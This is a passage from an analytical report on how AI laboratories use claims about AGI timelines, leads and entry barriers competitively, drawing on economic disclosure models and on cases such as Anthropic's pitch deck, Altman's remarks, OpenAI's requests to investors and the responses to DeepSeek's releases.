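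This pattern applies only when development costs are moderate and competition between the finished products is weak. Gill found four cases:

| Development cost | Competition between finished products | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Not too strong | Continues in secret, since nothing would make the follower quit |
| Moderate | Weak | Publishes promising results, but hides very good ones unless they would help the follower little |
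| Moderate | Strong | Always continues in secret, since the follower already expects it to |
| High | Not too weak | Continues only with good enough results, and can deter the follower by publishing them |

When costs are high and competition is strong enough, there is also a stable outcome in which the leader publishes nothing and the follower still fears the leader.

Gill's follower knows that the project is feasible, but the two firms in Song and Zhao's *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2018) don't know whether anyone can solve the first stage. The longer a firm works without success or news from its competitor, the more it suspects that the problem is impossible, and eventually it gives up. A firm that succeeds early publishes its solution and collects the reward for the first stage, even though the competitor can then start on the second. A firm that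 succeeds later keeps quiet, because an announcement would keep its competitor in the race and it hopes the competitor will soon give up.

Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, found that an early announcement can either deter a competitor or encourage it. They studied firms that have applied for a patent. The application normally stays secret for 18 months, but the firm can announce its existence earlier without giving technical details. This discourages a competitor from paying for its own research, because the competitor can no longer hope to be the only firm with the new technology. But the news is also encouraging, because if one firm has succeeded, others working on similar problems probably can too.

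In the model's illustrative example, research costs the competitor 0.33, and the competitor initially thinks each firm has a 50% chance of success. A success would be worth 2 to the competitor if the leader has failed, but only 0.375, the expected saving on licence fees, if the leader has succeeded.

If the two projects have nothing in common, news of the leader's success leaves the competitor with a 50% chance of gaining 0.375. That is an expected gain of about 0.19, so the competitor gives up research it would otherwise have done. If the projects are so similar that they must succeed or fail together, the same news makes the competitor certain of gaining 0.375, and it starts research it would otherwise have avoided. On a scale of similarity from 0 to 1, the announcement deters research below about 0.64, triggers it above about 0.78, and makes no difference in between.

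Angenendt and Ganglmair then studied 1,797 announcements of pending patents in US press releases from 2015 to 2021. As the model predicts, firms made fewer announcements in industries where companies' products, and so probably their research, were more similar. Announcements were also somewhat more common in industries where firms tend to retreat when a competitor expands. Of these industries, 35.2% had at least one announcement, compared with 29.8% of industries where firms tend to fight back.

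These data show when firms choose to announce, but not whether their competitors then gave up. Firms may also have motives other than deterrence. Announcements were more common in industries with many very small firms, which may be trying to attract investors. Angenendt and Ganglmair also assume in their model that a firm without a patent application can't pretend to have one, citing the legal penalties for false patent claims and the risk to the firm's reputation.

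### Which results apply to AGI?

Bayus, Jain and Rao's explanation of credible early dates mostly fails for AGI. Laboratories disagree about what the product is, few of their leaders promise a date on which anyone could use it, and nobody fines a company whose AGI is late. Without a penalty, the high-cost firm in the example can also promise month 7, so the promise is not evidence of low costs. Bayus, Jain and Rao's test for intentional delays fails too, because nobody can measure the delay of a product with no agreed definition or launch date. OpenAI's dated research goals are closer to ordinary preannouncements, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

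AI companies are also less exposed to Osborne's problem. A customer who pays monthly for a chatbot can use today's model while waiting for a better one, so a bold claim about AGI need not reduce current sales.

Reputation should do more to keep laboratories honest about their next model than about AGI. Laboratories release models often, and customers who feel misled about one can ignore claims about the next. But a leader who expects AGI to settle the competition sees it as the last product, and in Choi and colleagues' model, listeners have no reason to believe a firm's claims about its last product.

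Haan's result applies best because it requires no launch date and no penalty. Outsiders can test a laboratory's released models, but they can't see what it has developed internally. A newcomer who already suspects that the leader is close to AGI may therefore stay out, whether or not the suspicion is correct. The result depends on the leader's success leaving little profit for a newcomer. If several companies could make money from AGI, as several do from current models, entry might be worthwhile even if the leader is telling the truth. Haan also assumed a single established firm, whereas a newcomer in AI can compare the claims of several.

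Gill's case for publishing results is weak for frontier AI laboratories. Publication deters a follower by showing that the leader has not given up, and hardly anyone thinks that OpenAI or Google DeepMind is about to give up on AGI. If competitors already expect a laboratory to continue, publishing its methods only helps them. A vague claim to know how to build AGI reveals no methods, but it also lacks the evidence that makes a published result convincing. Gill's model also assumes that a competitor takes the same share of the follower's earnings however good the competitor's product is. This limitation matters a great deal in a race that the first company to reach AGI might win outright, because evidence of a large lead could deter followers much more than it does in the model.

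The work on uncertain research suggests that many timeline claims encourage competitors. Frontier laboratories train broadly similar models on similar chips, so one laboratory's success suggests that the others are more likely to succeed too. This places the laboratories nearer the end of Angenendt and Ganglmair's scale where an announcement triggers research, although no patent protects AGI and the exact thresholds don't carry over. Ofek and Turut's model also supports this conclusion, because the more people trust a laboratory's judgement, the more its optimism signals an opportunity to competitors.

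A claim that AGI is near should therefore deter newcomers only if they believe they can't reach it in time or that nothing will be left for them when they do. Lead claims and barrier claims address those beliefs directly. With a date claim, newcomers have to infer this themselves, and they may instead conclude that they should start now.

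## Have claims of an unbeatable lead kept new AI laboratories out?

The two bluntest claims of an unbeatable lead date from the first half of 2023. Anthropic made one in a document for investors, and Altman made the other in Delhi when asked about Indian start-ups.

### Anthropic's pitch deck

In April 2023, TechCrunch obtained the pitch deck for Anthropic's Series C fundraising round. According to Slashdot's summary of the story, *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It planned to build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

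Newcomers learned of the claim in Anthropic's investor deck only because TechCrunch obtained a copy. Anthropic may have guessed that the deck would leak, but relying on a leak would be an odd way to warn off rivals. When Anthropic announced the completed funding round in May 2023, it wrote about growing its team and meeting demand for reliable and trustworthy AI. If it had been trying to deter newcomers, it would have included the claim in that public announcement.

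The claim makes more sense as a sales pitch. Anthropic was not the leader in early 2023, since OpenAI had just released GPT-4. If the leaders of 2025 and 2026 were going to stay ahead for good, anyone who wanted a share in one of them had to invest soon. Anthropic would have wanted investors to believe this whether or not it was true, and they could not check it until after they had invested. The fact that the deck was private therefore doesn't make this claim more credible.

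A newcomer who believed the claim could also have taken it as a reason to hurry. If nobody could catch up after 2025 or 2026, new laboratories still had two or three years to try, and the deck included an estimate of what that would cost.

The forecast cannot be judged yet, because it concerns the models that come after those of 2025 and 2026. Earlier leads were not permanent. In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described OpenAI, despite its early lead with ChatGPT, as "playing catch-up" to Anthropic. But Anthropic was already competing in 2023, so its success is weak evidence about the chances of a company starting from nothing.

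### What Altman called hopeless

Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who used to run Google's business in India, asked Altman at an Economic Times event in June 2023 whether an Indian start-up could build foundation models, the large general models that other AI products rely on. According to Analytics Drift, he asked where a team of "three super-smart engineers", with "not 100, but USD 10 million each", could build something substantial.

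In a reply quoted by Dixit (2023) in *'Taken out of context'*, Altman said OpenAI would tell people that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". He said it was their job to try anyway, and that he believed both things.

Altman was almost certainly right about the engineers. Two months earlier, Anthropic had estimated that its next model would cost $1 billion, a hundred times the $10 million in the question. It is hard to think of anyone he could have deterred, because a team with $10 million would not have trained a frontier model whatever he said.

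Retellings of Altman's answer soon left out the budget he had been asked about. CP Gurnani, chief executive of the Indian IT company Tech Mahindra, tweeted that Altman had called it "pretty hopeless for Indian companies to try and compete", and accepted the challenge. Altman replied on 10 June that people had taken him out of context. He said the question was about competing with $10 million, "which I really do think is not going to work", and that he had still told people to try (Business Today, 2023).

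He also doesn't seem to have been trying to keep India out of AI. In the same week, he said that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea" (Phartiyal, 2023, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*). A government could spend far more than three engineers and might become a much more serious competitor.

Altman returned to the subject in Delhi in February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's success made people question how much a good model had to cost. According to Storyboard18, he still thought it was expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models, which are general models that have not yet had specialised training. But he thought small reasoning models had become "doable", though not cheap. The barrier he described was therefore narrower than the one in his 2023 answer.

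The original remark may have encouraged entry, if it had any effect at all. Tech Mahindra released Indus, a model for Hindi and its dialects, in 2024. But Indus was far smaller than a frontier model, and Gurnani told Dixit that the company had been working on generative AI since 2015 or 2016, so it might have built Indus without the remark.

### OpenAI's requests to investors

A leader can also make entry harder by discouraging investors from funding its competitors. OpenAI's executives were discussing this by October 2022, after Reid Hoffman, an early OpenAI investor and board member, co-founded a rival laboratory, Inflection. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published messages from the Musk v. Altman lawsuit. In them, Altman wrote that OpenAI now had the leverage to ask new investors for "a soft promise" not to invest in competitors. Brockman planned to ask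 one potential investor to take part in a share sale on condition that he didn't back competitors building AGI or large models.

Two years later, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. It asked investors in the round not to fund five other companies, according to *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI*, a Reuters report published by techpartner.news. Three of the five trained large models: Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the new company of OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other two, Perplexity and Glean, made AI search products. The request was not legally binding and did not cover existing investments.

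Venture capitalists traditionally avoid backing direct competitors, but they had become less strict about this in AI. In *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, Mascarenhas compared some investors' practice of holding shares in several laboratories to buying an index fund. In *Will OpenAI’s Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?*, Clark thought OpenAI's request stood out because so many investors were hedging this way.

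Altman gave a different account under oath. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he denied telling any investor in the October 2024 round that they could take part only if they didn't invest in competitors. He said OpenAI had told certain investors with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose this access if they made "non-passive investments" in a competitor. His denial covers only the 2024 round, so it doesn't conflict with the messages from 2022.

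Musk and xAI had asked the court to stop OpenAI from making or enforcing agreements with investors not to fund its competitors. Their main evidence was three newspaper articles, and they could not produce a declaration from any investor confirming them. xAI's finance chief said that one OpenAI investor had refused to invest in xAI because of OpenAI's request. The judge called such statements hearsay, and xAI had also submitted them too late. She took no position on what had happened, but found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm. It had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors.

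xAI also tried to use a lead claim as evidence. It argued that the first companies in the AI market had such large advantages that the harm to xAI would be permanent, and cited a statement by Microsoft's chief executive that OpenAI had enjoyed a "two-year lead". The judge replied that this statement alone could not support such a sweeping argument, especially given xAI's own success.

The other companies on the list also kept attracting money. S&P Global (2024) reported in November 2024 that Perplexity was in talks to raise about $500 million at a valuation of $8 billion. SSI reportedly raised another $2 billion in April 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI was still trying to persuade investors of its advantages that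 year by telling them how much more computing power it had than Anthropic.

The request may still have made fundraising slower or more expensive for these companies, but it could not do much more as long as other investors were willing to pay. Such a request also depends on lead claims, because investors will give up a competitor's shares only if they think OpenAI's are worth more.

### Who entered anyway

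Several well-funded laboratories entered after the start of 2023:

| Laboratory | Began | Early funding | Founders' stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | More than $11 billion by March 2025 | Musk's commitment to open-source AI |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Money from High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund | Curiosity about AGI, ahead of profit |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | About $1 billion by October 2024 | To build superintelligence as directly as possible |
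| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | $2 billion in July 2025 | To spread knowledge of frontier AI beyond the top laboratories |
| Reflection AI | 2024, with frontier models as its aim from 2025 | $2 billion in October 2025 | To offer open models at the frontier |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | About $1 billion in March 2026 | A belief that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence |

Musk founded xAI before either of the 2023 claims became public, so he wasn't defying them. He did say in an April 2023 Fox News interview that he was starting late. DeepSeek began a month after Altman's remark. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, could pay for it from his hedge fund, so he didn't need to persuade investors that OpenAI was beatable.

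Sutskever and Mira Murati are the most informative cases. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until May 2024, and Murati, who later founded Thinking Machines, was its chief technology officer until September 2024. They knew far more about OpenAI's progress than any outsider could learn from Altman's interviews, so he could hardly have misled them about it. Either they thought OpenAI was still a long way from AGI, or they thought a new laboratory was worth starting even if OpenAI was close.

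The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024) noted that SSI had raised its first $1 billion on the promise of superintelligence alone, with no product. SSI's investors had heard the same lead claims as everyone else and still invested, probably because Sutskever's record was harder to fake than anything a competitor had said about its own lead.

Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta who founded AMI Labs, had another reason to ignore the leaders' claims. Their lead is in language models, which he thinks are the wrong kind of model and expects to fail.

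### Who gave up

Other companies stopped trying to build frontier models. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, the same month as Altman's "hopeless" remark, so investors had not yet given up on newcomers. But in March 2024, two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft. Its new chief executive, Sean White, later said the company would not compete to build the next generation of models.

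Adept, which was building AI agents, lost its leaders to Amazon in June 2024. It said its original plan would have required a lot of attention to raising money for foundation models. That autumn, the chatbot company Character.AI became "the latest startup to throw in the towel on making AI models" (Fortune, 2024). Its interim chief executive, Dom Perella, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become too expensive even for a very large start-up.

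None of these companies blamed a competitor's claims. They cited a lack of money, which suggests that the cost of training drove them out. But a company can also run short of money because investors believe no one can catch the leaders, and its founders may never learn why an investor said no.

When Inflection left, Microsoft reportedly paid it about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a similar deal with Character.AI. If newcomers can expect such a deal when they fail, claims of a lead deter them less. In the earlier entry example, a newcomer that challenges a leader close to AGI loses $1 billion on average. If it could recover $1 billion through a similar deal whenever it failed, its average loss would be only $0.1 billion.

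### How a claim can make the prize look larger

The entry example also held the prize fixed, but a leader's claim that AGI is close implies that the prize will come sooner, which makes it worth more today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a prize of $67 billion is worth $10 billion today if it is 20 years away and about $42 billion if it is five years away. A believable claim that AGI is five years away rather than 20 could therefore quadruple the prize's present value, even if expectations of what AGI can do stay the same.

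With a larger prize, entry can be worthwhile even against a leader that is close:

| Value of the prize today | Entry against a leader that is far from AGI | Entry against a leader that is close |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | +$2 billion | −$1 billion |
| $20 billion | +$6 billion | 0 |
| $40 billion | +$14 billion | +$2 billion |

Before hearing any claim, the newcomer valued entry at $0.5 billion. If it then hears that the leader is close to AGI, believes this completely, and raises its estimate of the prize to $40 billion, entry is worth $2 billion, four times as much as before. The claim makes entry more attractive whenever it leads the newcomer to value the prize at more than $25 billion.

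Suppose a new laboratory expects to spend $2 billion for a 10% chance of winning a $40 billion prize, and will enter if its expected winnings exceed the cost. A claim that a rival has an unbeatable lead would keep it out only if it then put its chance of winning below 5%. A claim about the cost of training would have to convince it that entry costs more than $4 billion.

Anthropic's deck shows both effects. Just before the sentence about companies being too far ahead, Anthropic wrote that its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". Anyone who believed both sentences would have thought that the potential rewards were enormous and that the time to compete for them was running out. This gave investors a reason to fund Anthropic, but also a reason to fund another company that could move quickly.

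A newcomer who expected to have no chance of winning would stay out however large the prize was. In autumn 2026, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told OpenAI's employees about one such outcome, in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs". But he was describing three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, so the remark is not a prediction that OpenAI would do this to its competitors.

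### The laboratories that nobody founded

The record of new laboratories is biased because it omits people who decided against founding one. Claims of an unbeatable lead did not stop Musk or Sutskever, but they may have deterred many lesser-known people.

The list of entrants is what one would expect if claims of an unbeatable lead had worked well at deterring everyone else. Those who entered are the people such claims are least likely to deter. Musk is one of the richest people in the world, Liang had a hedge fund, and Sutskever, Murati and LeCun were famous enough to raise a billion dollars or more before they had sold anything.

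But one would expect the same list if the claims had no effect. Training a frontier model costs so much that unknown founders would struggle to enter even if every leading laboratory kept quiet about its lead. A founder who builds an application on someone else's model may have believed Altman, or may just have been deterred by the price of chips.

Better evidence would have to separate the effect of the claims from the effect of training costs. Venture capital firms' memos explaining why they turned companies down between 2023 and 2026 would show how often investors mentioned a leader's claims. Researchers could also count the new companies that try to train large models and those that only build applications, before and after a prominent claim. If only the first number fell while training costs stayed the same, that would suggest the claim deterred new laboratories. It would also help to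 interview senior researchers who considered leaving a large laboratory to start their own but stayed.

The lawsuit over OpenAI's requests came closest to producing such evidence. xAI had a strong reason to find investors who had turned it down because of OpenAI, but could offer only its finance chief's account of what one of them had told him. This is weak evidence against a large hidden effect, since investors who own shares in OpenAI, or hope to buy some, have good reasons not to testify for Musk. The lawsuit also concerns a request that OpenAI tied to access to its confidential information. An investor who avoided a new laboratory because of a claim in a pitch deck or on stage would be harder to find, and might not remember where the idea came from.

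## What did AI companies say about AGI after DeepSeek's releases?

In January 2025, DeepSeek's models led many investors to question whether frontier AI needed vast capital. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic responded within days, so readers can compare their statements from just before and just after a competitor's success.

### From V3 to the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and said it cost $5.6 million to train. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this a "joke of a budget" (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). In the week of 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it built by training V3 further in step-by-step reasoning. R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and anyone could download R1 and build on it.

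DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store over the weekend. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (The Next Web, 2026) put the loss at roughly $600 billion.

Investors had valued chip makers and laboratories on the assumption that better AI would need ever more chips. A cheap model also weakens claims meant to discourage newcomers. In the earlier entry example, a newcomer facing a leader close to AGI would have had to pay $2 billion for a 10% chance of a $10 billion prize, so it stayed out. If the newcomer concluded from DeepSeek's budget that entry would cost less than $1 billion, it would enter even if it believed everything the leader said. An open model also gives the newcomer a head start, but it can shrink the prize, because customers can run it without paying its developer.

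The $5.6 million figure left out the cost of hundreds of earlier experiments and the later fine-tuning, as Gregory Allen pointed out in written testimony to a US House committee. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" for similar reasons, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. DeepSeek's success therefore does little to refute Altman's 2023 remark that it was "hopeless" to compete with $10 million.

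### Altman's posts

Altman replied on X on 27 January, US time. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) reproduced his first post, in which he called R1 impressive, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price". He could hardly have denied that R1 was impressive, since anyone could try it. By stressing the price, he left open how impressive it was as a step towards AGI.

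Altman also wrote that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models". He claimed that OpenAI would be ahead in the future but gave no evidence. OpenAI had announced a month earlier that it was testing o3, which gave the claim some support, but Altman didn't mention o3 or any other model.

He then called the new competition invigorating and promised to "pull up some releases", meaning that OpenAI would bring them forward. This was the only change he committed OpenAI to making. Releasing a model early can leave a laboratory less time for testing, so the promise was a little more than talk. But he didn't say which releases he meant or how much earlier they would come, which made it hard to hold him to it.

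Altman also wrote that "more compute is more important now than ever before to succeed at our mission", as Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* reported. This was his most direct answer to the sell-off. Literally, the statement is about what OpenAI needs, and it would be true even if DeepSeek could copy o1 cheaply, but many investors would have taken it to mean that nobody will reach AGI without enormous data centres.

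His second argument for chips was that the world would want to use "a LOT" of AI. Even if models become cheap to train, running them for everybody takes a great deal of computing power. Demand for chips could therefore keep growing whatever DeepSeek had spent on R1, which probably made this the better of his two arguments.

Altman mentioned AGI last, writing that he looked "forward to bringing you all AGI and beyond", without giving a date or a definition. This was a shorter and vaguer version of what he had written three weeks earlier in *Reflections*. He did not retract his recent advice to cut expectations "100x" in these posts.

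Some people still inferred a date for AGI. Business Standard, for example, reported that Altman's earlier post had set out a plan to deploy AGI in 2025, but he had written only that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year.

### A smaller lead

During a Reddit Q&A on 31 January, somebody asked Altman whether DeepSeek had changed his plans. He called R1 a very good model and said OpenAI would produce better ones, "but we will maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025).

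Altman gave up part of his claim to a lead within four days of making it. This concession is easier to believe than Monday's promise because a leader has little reason to understate its lead to newcomers or investors. It did partly serve OpenAI's interest, though, since a shrinking lead is also an argument for spending more on computing power.

In the same session, he said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness and needed a different open-source strategy, though some colleagues disagreed and changing it was not the top priority. OpenAI later released an open model, gpt-oss, and Gordon credits DeepSeek with pushing it to do so. So DeepSeek's success had a more visible effect on OpenAI's products than on its claims about AGI. Altman had noted in his 2022 email to the board that an open model can also serve OpenAI's competitive interests.

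### Amodei's essay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the most detailed reply, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, on 29 January. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. He argued that companies still spend as much as before, or more, because a better model is worth so much to them.

Matching an old model therefore gets cheaper even as building a leading one gets more expensive. At Amodei's rate, a model that costs $100 million this year would cost about $25 million next year and $6 million the year after. A company one or two years behind can look very efficient even if frontier models are no cheaper to build.

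Amodei then applied this cost trend to V3. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before V3 for "a few $10M's". Ordinary progress would have made such a model three to four times cheaper in that time, and he thought V3 was far enough behind the American models to account for another factor of two. A model costing an eighth as much would be on trend. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is an eighth of about $45 million, so V3 beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more than that. Amodei didn't give Sonnet's exact cost, so readers can't tell whether V3 beat the trend.

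He added that DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, which would put its total spending much closer to the American laboratories' spending than the $5.6 million figure suggested.

One of these disclosures could have encouraged newcomers. Anthropic's 2023 investor deck had put the cost of its next model at $1 billion, but its chief executive now wrote that Sonnet, one of its best models, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a single training run is only part of what a laboratory spends. Still, if he had mainly wanted to scare off competitors, he would have kept quiet about Sonnet's training cost.

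Amodei was much more specific about the future than Altman. He avoided the term AGI and wrote about AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", a more demanding standard than most definitions of AGI. He wrote that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek's releases did not change his forecast, because he had already allowed for falling costs.

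Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, agreed that American companies would soon have made the same savings. But he objected that Amodei wrote about the chips and the dates as if they were known facts. He also thought DeepSeek had "rattled" Amodei, though he found Amodei's essay far more substantive than Altman's reply.

Amodei also said that laboratories had only just begun to train models to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, so spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million still brought huge gains. The barrier to entry was therefore low for the time being, and several companies could build good reasoning models. He called this a "crossover point" and predicted that it would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose to hundreds of millions and then billions.

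This was the boldest prediction in the essay, and it has not held up well. Fifteen months later, according to Gordon, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Knowledge Atlas and DeepSeek had all released strong open models that year. One could defend a narrower claim, that only a few companies can build the best reasoning models. Amodei came close to this claim when he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that many companies would soon make models as good as R1 cheaply, while some, probably including DeepSeek, would spend far more on stronger ones.

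### What DeepSeek's founder had said

Liang Wenfeng did not respond to the Americans with his own timeline claim. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report from the week of the sell-off, said he had given two interviews to the Chinese outlet Waves and otherwise stayed mostly out of public view. DeepSeek didn't respond to a request for another interview.

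He had already rejected the usual claims about barriers in the second of those interviews, in July 2024, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated. He said that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, that more investment does not mean more innovation, and that keeping technology secret protects a company only temporarily. "Even OpenAI's closed source approach can't prevent others from catching up," he said.

Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that American bans on selling advanced chips to China were. He estimated that Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because they were half as efficient in their models and training and half as efficient in their use of data. Liang and Amodei disagreed about money but agreed that chips were the bottleneck. Liang said so six months before the sell-off, while describing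 his own company's weakness.

Meta and DeepSeek both gave developers free access to their models, so they competed directly. Axios named Meta among the companies alarmed by the news.

### What changed after R1

| Subject | Before R1 | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman on AGI | "Confident we know how to build AGI"; no date | "AGI and beyond"; no date |
| Altman on OpenAI's lead | OpenAI is "in the lead" | "Much better models", then "less of a lead" |
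| Altman on barriers | OpenAI turned out to need a "crazy amount of capital" | Computing power matters more than ever |
| OpenAI's releases | o3 in testing | Some releases to come earlier |
| Amodei on dates | 2026 or 2027, by his own later account | Most likely 2026 or 2027 |
| Anthropic on barriers | Leaders of 2025 and 2026 will be "too far ahead" | Millions of chips, tens of billions of dollars |

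Neither Amodei nor Altman moved up a forecast for AGI after DeepSeek's releases. Altman had not given a date. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the critical period would come in "2026, 2027, or at the latest, 2030", and said he had written the same in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay published months before R1. A year after the sell-off, he still thought powerful AI could be one to two years away, according to Fortune (2026).

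If the two had been using dates to answer competitors, they would probably have named earlier ones that week. They didn't, which counts against the simplest theory of escalation, but the dates may still have had a competitive purpose. Repeating an old date can reassure investors who have begun to doubt it. A sincere forecaster who thought V3 was on trend would also have kept the same date.

The barrier claims did change. Altman had said that OpenAI's founders discovered long ago that they needed capital, and after R1 he described computing power as an urgent need. In 2025, Anthropic's Amodei wrote that the United States might turn a temporary lead over China into a "durable advantage", because AI can help build better AI. This was much the same argument as in the 2023 deck, but applied to countries instead of companies.

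### Reassurance, policy or honest analysis?

A desire to reassure investors explains Altman's posts quite well. He wrote them on the day of the sell-off, and they addressed investors' two worries, OpenAI's lead and the demand for chips. That motive explains the Reddit answer less well, because investors would not have welcomed the news that the lead was shrinking.

It also explains only part of Amodei's essay. He wrote that people had "greatly overstated" the threat to American AI companies, and he called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". But he also praised DeepSeek's "genuine and impressive innovations". He told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek might now belong to the small group of companies that can train frontier models. Anthropic's investors had not needed to worry about DeepSeek a year earlier.

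Amodei's stated purpose was to persuade the US government to tighten its controls on chip exports to China, as he had urged a few weeks before the essay. His argument depends on both his early date for powerful AI and his claim that building it will take millions of chips. He accepted that Chinese chip makers would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, so export controls can decide who gets powerful AI first only if it arrives sooner than that. The number of chips matters because a company can smuggle tens of thousands of them but would struggle to hide a million. If powerful AI took only 50,000 chips, DeepSeek would already have had enough.

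A commentary from Brookings, an American think tank, argues conversely that if superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen the controls. Amodei therefore had a reason to keep his timeline after R1, though that doesn't mean he chose it to justify export controls. Anyone who sincerely expects powerful AI by 2027, and thinks it will take millions of chips, has a good reason to favour them.

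The policy argument is also hard to separate from competition, since controls that keep chips from DeepSeek protect Anthropic from a rival. Most claims about high barriers to entry deter a newcomer only if it or its funders believe them. This one could work even if Liang and his investors don't believe it, because officials in Washington who think chips are decisive could raise the barrier themselves by cutting off the supply.

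The essay's analysis of costs holds up best. Allen and Bank of America raised similar objections to the $5.6 million figure, and even Marcus accepted the main point. Amodei also predicted that American companies would soon match DeepSeek's savings, and by September 2026 OpenAI was undercutting one of DeepSeek's prices. Prices are only a rough guide to training costs, but they moved in the direction he expected. The deadline for his forecast of powerful AI is the end of 2027. Only his prediction about reasoning models looks wrong, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in people believing it.

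### V4 and a calmer market

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. V4-Pro, the larger version, cost $3.48 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), when OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25. DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical report that the model was about three to six months behind the best American ones, even though the company's last big release had wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off Nvidia's market value.

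This time Nvidia closed the day at a market value of $5 trillion, according to Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei-powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* (2026). Share prices moved more in China. Gordon reported that shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, rose 10% in Hong Kong, while shares in DeepSeek's competitors MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas fell more than 9%. Analysts told Reuters's Baptista that investors had come to expect cheap models and new competitors, and that share prices already reflected this.

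Amodei's cost curve suggests another reason for calm. If training costs fall fourfold a year, a company three to six months behind can match the leader's model for only about 30% to 50% less. To get that close, DeepSeek must have spent much more than the budget that caused the panic in 2025, cut costs much faster than the trend, or learned from its rivals' models. Only the faster cost cuts would threaten the idea that frontier AI needs a lot of capital.

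OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of "illicit" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar accusation the day before DeepSeek released V4, and China's foreign ministry called it groundless. Neither Gordon's report nor Baptista's quotes Altman or Amodei responding to V4 with a statement about AGI.

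Accusing a rival of distillation can serve some of the same purpose as a barrier claim. A laboratory that depends on copying the leaders can follow them but will struggle to overtake them, so investors in the leaders have less to fear. In January 2025, Amodei declined to take a position on whether DeepSeek had distilled the leaders' models, but by 2026 Anthropic was accusing it of doing so.

Cheap Chinese models could still worry investors, however. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 revived doubts about AI spending in July 2026, as chip shares fell into a bear market, according to *Otro "momento DeepSeek" puede estar cocinándose y el Nasdaq ya lo descuenta* (Muñoz-Gallego, 2026). The analysts who thought in April that share prices already reflected such competition were at best partly right.

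By September, the laboratories were competing on price. DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1-Flash on 10 September, a smaller model that outperformed V4-Pro and replaced it. Twelve days later, OpenAI priced GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens, below even DeepSeek's off-peak rate, as 金融界's *DeepSeek迎来最强对手* (2026) reported. Luna scored 37 on one index of model ability, slightly below V4.1-Flash's 39. Anthropic cut the price of its flagship model on the same day, and the Nasdaq closed at a record high.

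Prices across the industry had been falling since March, so DeepSeek was probably not the only cause. But cutting prices is a response to a cheap competitor that customers can check at once, unlike a statement about AGI. OpenAI made its claim about AGI's arrival a week before V4.1-Flash came out, so the claim was not a reply to that model.

### DeepSeek starts raising money

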